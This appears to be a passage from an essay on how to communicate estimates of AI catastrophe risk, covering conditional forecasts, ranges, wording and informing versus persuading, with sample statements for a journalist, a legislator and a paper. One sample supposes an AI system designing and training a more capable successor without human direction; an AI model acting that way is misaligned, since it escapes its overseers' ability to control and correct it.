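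Forecasters often don't state what they assume governments and companies will do, although Kestin and Soares did for their Harvard audience. Suppose two researchers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent without strict new laws and 4 percent with them. If one thinks such laws have a 25 percent chance of passing and the other 75 percent, their overall estimates are 10 and 6 percent. Readers who see only the overall estimates could mistake this disagreement about politics for one about AI.

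A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so the overall chance of extinction might be close to zero. It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. A legislator likewise needs to compare the risk with and without a law. The forecaster should hold everything else the same in that comparison, because governments may pass strict laws when AI has started to look dangerous. The risk in worlds with strict laws could then be higher even if the laws help.

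If the forecaster adds a word such as "unlikely", it should follow the number, because readers of "20% likelihood (unlikely)" are much less prone to imagine something that never happens than readers who see the word first. Whether the word suggests that the event will or won't happen also affects how people judge her later. In Teigen's (2025) experiment on oil prices, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20 and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had a higher probability in mind. But when others imagined that the price did reach $20, two-thirds said the forecaster who said "possible" had been more right.

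A range can show that an estimate is imprecise, but the evidence on how people use ranges is mixed. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance cites a study in which people found a range more useful than a single figure when the chance was high but less useful when it was low, for reasons that were unclear. In the fire and flood experiments, at least, experts who gave a range lost no more credibility than those who gave a single figure.

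A range also needs a best estimate beside it. Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach about 5 percent, gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent. Someone with that range might think each doubling within it is equally likely, so that 1 to 2 percent is as likely as 10 to 20 percent. Her median would then be 2 percent, but her average would be about 6.7 percent. She should use the average in the simple rule for precautions, and few readers could work it out from the two ends of the range.

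Readers also need to know where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind every forecast, and answering Lohn's two questions is a quick way to do so. The forecaster should also say which systems she means. Fox 11 Los Angeles reported Hubinger's caveat about present models but left it out of the headline. Splitting the total into a probability for each cause might backfire, since people in the flea-bite experiments thought the infection less likely when they saw the component probabilities.

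Hubinger and Coxon said more about the danger than about the remedy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't answered the question "What are we supposed to do about it?" Numbers convey recommendations poorly. Students deciding whether to salt roads did best when they had both the chance of freezing and advice. A researcher can also state the probability at which she thinks a precaution is justified. If she says "I'd support this even if the chance were 1 percent," a listener who rejects her estimate of 10 percent can still agree with her about the precaution.

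Finally, the forecaster can explain in advance what a decade without a catastrophe would mean. In Caviola's Study 9, people blamed a warner less after a false alarm if she had said that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing. To keep this caveat from becoming a permanent excuse, she can add predictions that people can check sooner. Harford argues for forecasting smaller AI disasters because people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones.

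### One sentence for three readers

Suppose a researcher tells a reporter, "There's a 10% chance of doom." When pressed, she says she means AI killing nearly everyone by the end of 2036 if governments pass no new laws. She could defend any estimate from 3% to 25%. She also thinks mandatory safety tests would lower the chance to 7%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

For a journalist, she might say:

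> If governments pass no new laws, I think there's about a 10 percent chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by the end of 2036. It probably won't happen, and I'm worried about future systems rather than today's. That's my own judgment, and many experts think the chance is far lower. But 10 percent is high enough that companies should have to pass outside safety tests before they build much more powerful systems.

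The opening sentence contains the event, the date, the condition and the number because the journalist may print only that sentence. This version leaves out the range, the evidence, any way to check her estimate before 2036, and how much the tests would help.

For a legislator, the effect of the law matters more:

> If Congress passes no new law, I put the chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2036 at about 10 percent, though I could defend anything from 3 to 25. If Congress required outside safety tests this year and let regulators stop any project that failed, I'd put it at about 7 percent. These are judgments, and nobody has data that could confirm them. If the chance without the tests were only 1 percent, I'd still support requiring them, but I wouldn't support a long halt.

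She estimates that the tests would remove 30 percent of the risk. If she considers them worthwhile at a 1 percent risk, she must think they cost no more than 0.3 percent of what the catastrophe would destroy (0.01 × 0.3). A legislator can compare that limit with his own estimate of their cost.

However, the difference between 10 and 7 percent is probably the least reliable number in the statement, because it depends on two guesses. It is also the number a legislator is most likely to use. Multiplying 3 percent by the world's population gives about 250 million expected deaths, which sounds like the result of a careful calculation. This version also leaves out how the catastrophe would happen, so the legislator can't judge for himself whether tests would prevent it.

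A research paper has room for definitions and a way to check the forecast:

> I estimate a probability of 0.10 (range 0.03 to 0.25) that AI will directly cause the deaths of at least 99 percent of people by December 31, 2036, assuming no government adopts new binding limits on AI development. The range covers values I might reach after another month of study. The estimate is a judgment, not the output of a model. The main evidence for this outcome is that developers have no reliable method of aligning systems more capable than people. The main evidence against it is that no AI system has come close to causing such harm, and that companies may find a reliable alignment method in time. I give a probability of 0.5 that an AI system will design and train a more capable successor without human direction by the end of 2029. My estimate will rise to 0.16 if that happens and fall to 0.04 if it doesn't.

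The last two figures must average to her current estimate, and they do, since 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. Readers in 2030 can check whether she changed her mind as she promised. But her narrow definition excludes a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive, so the paper gives no total for all the outcomes she fears. It also recommends no action. Few people outside the field will read to the end, and a reporter who does may still write that she sees a 10 percent chance of doom.

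### When informing people and moving them conflict

Including "It probably won't happen" makes the journalist's version more accurate, but it also gives readers a reason to stop worrying, so a campaigner would be tempted to cut it. She might also choose the longest time horizon, mention causes without giving their separate probabilities, or compare AI to a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. She could do all of this without saying anything false. A company that opposed regulation could use similar methods to make the risk seem smaller, by quoting the risk for the next 12 months and calling it "very unlikely".

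It can be hard to tell from an audience's reaction whether a speaker has informed people or only persuaded them. Kestin and Soares report that after Soares's talk at Harvard, 60 percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. We would expect a larger change among the newcomers if the talk informed them, since they had the most to learn, but also if they were simply easier to persuade.

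A better check is to ask listeners what the researcher believes. Listeners who understood her should be able to repeat the event, the date and the number, and say that she expects the catastrophe not to happen. A wording that leaves people less able to report these points informs them less well, even if it makes them more willing to support a law.

Putting the recommendation in a separate sentence avoids some of this conflict, because the researcher can argue for a law without making the risk sound larger than she thinks it is. Some people will understand her 10 percent estimate and still decide that the law isn't worth passing. If her aim was to inform them, she has succeeded.
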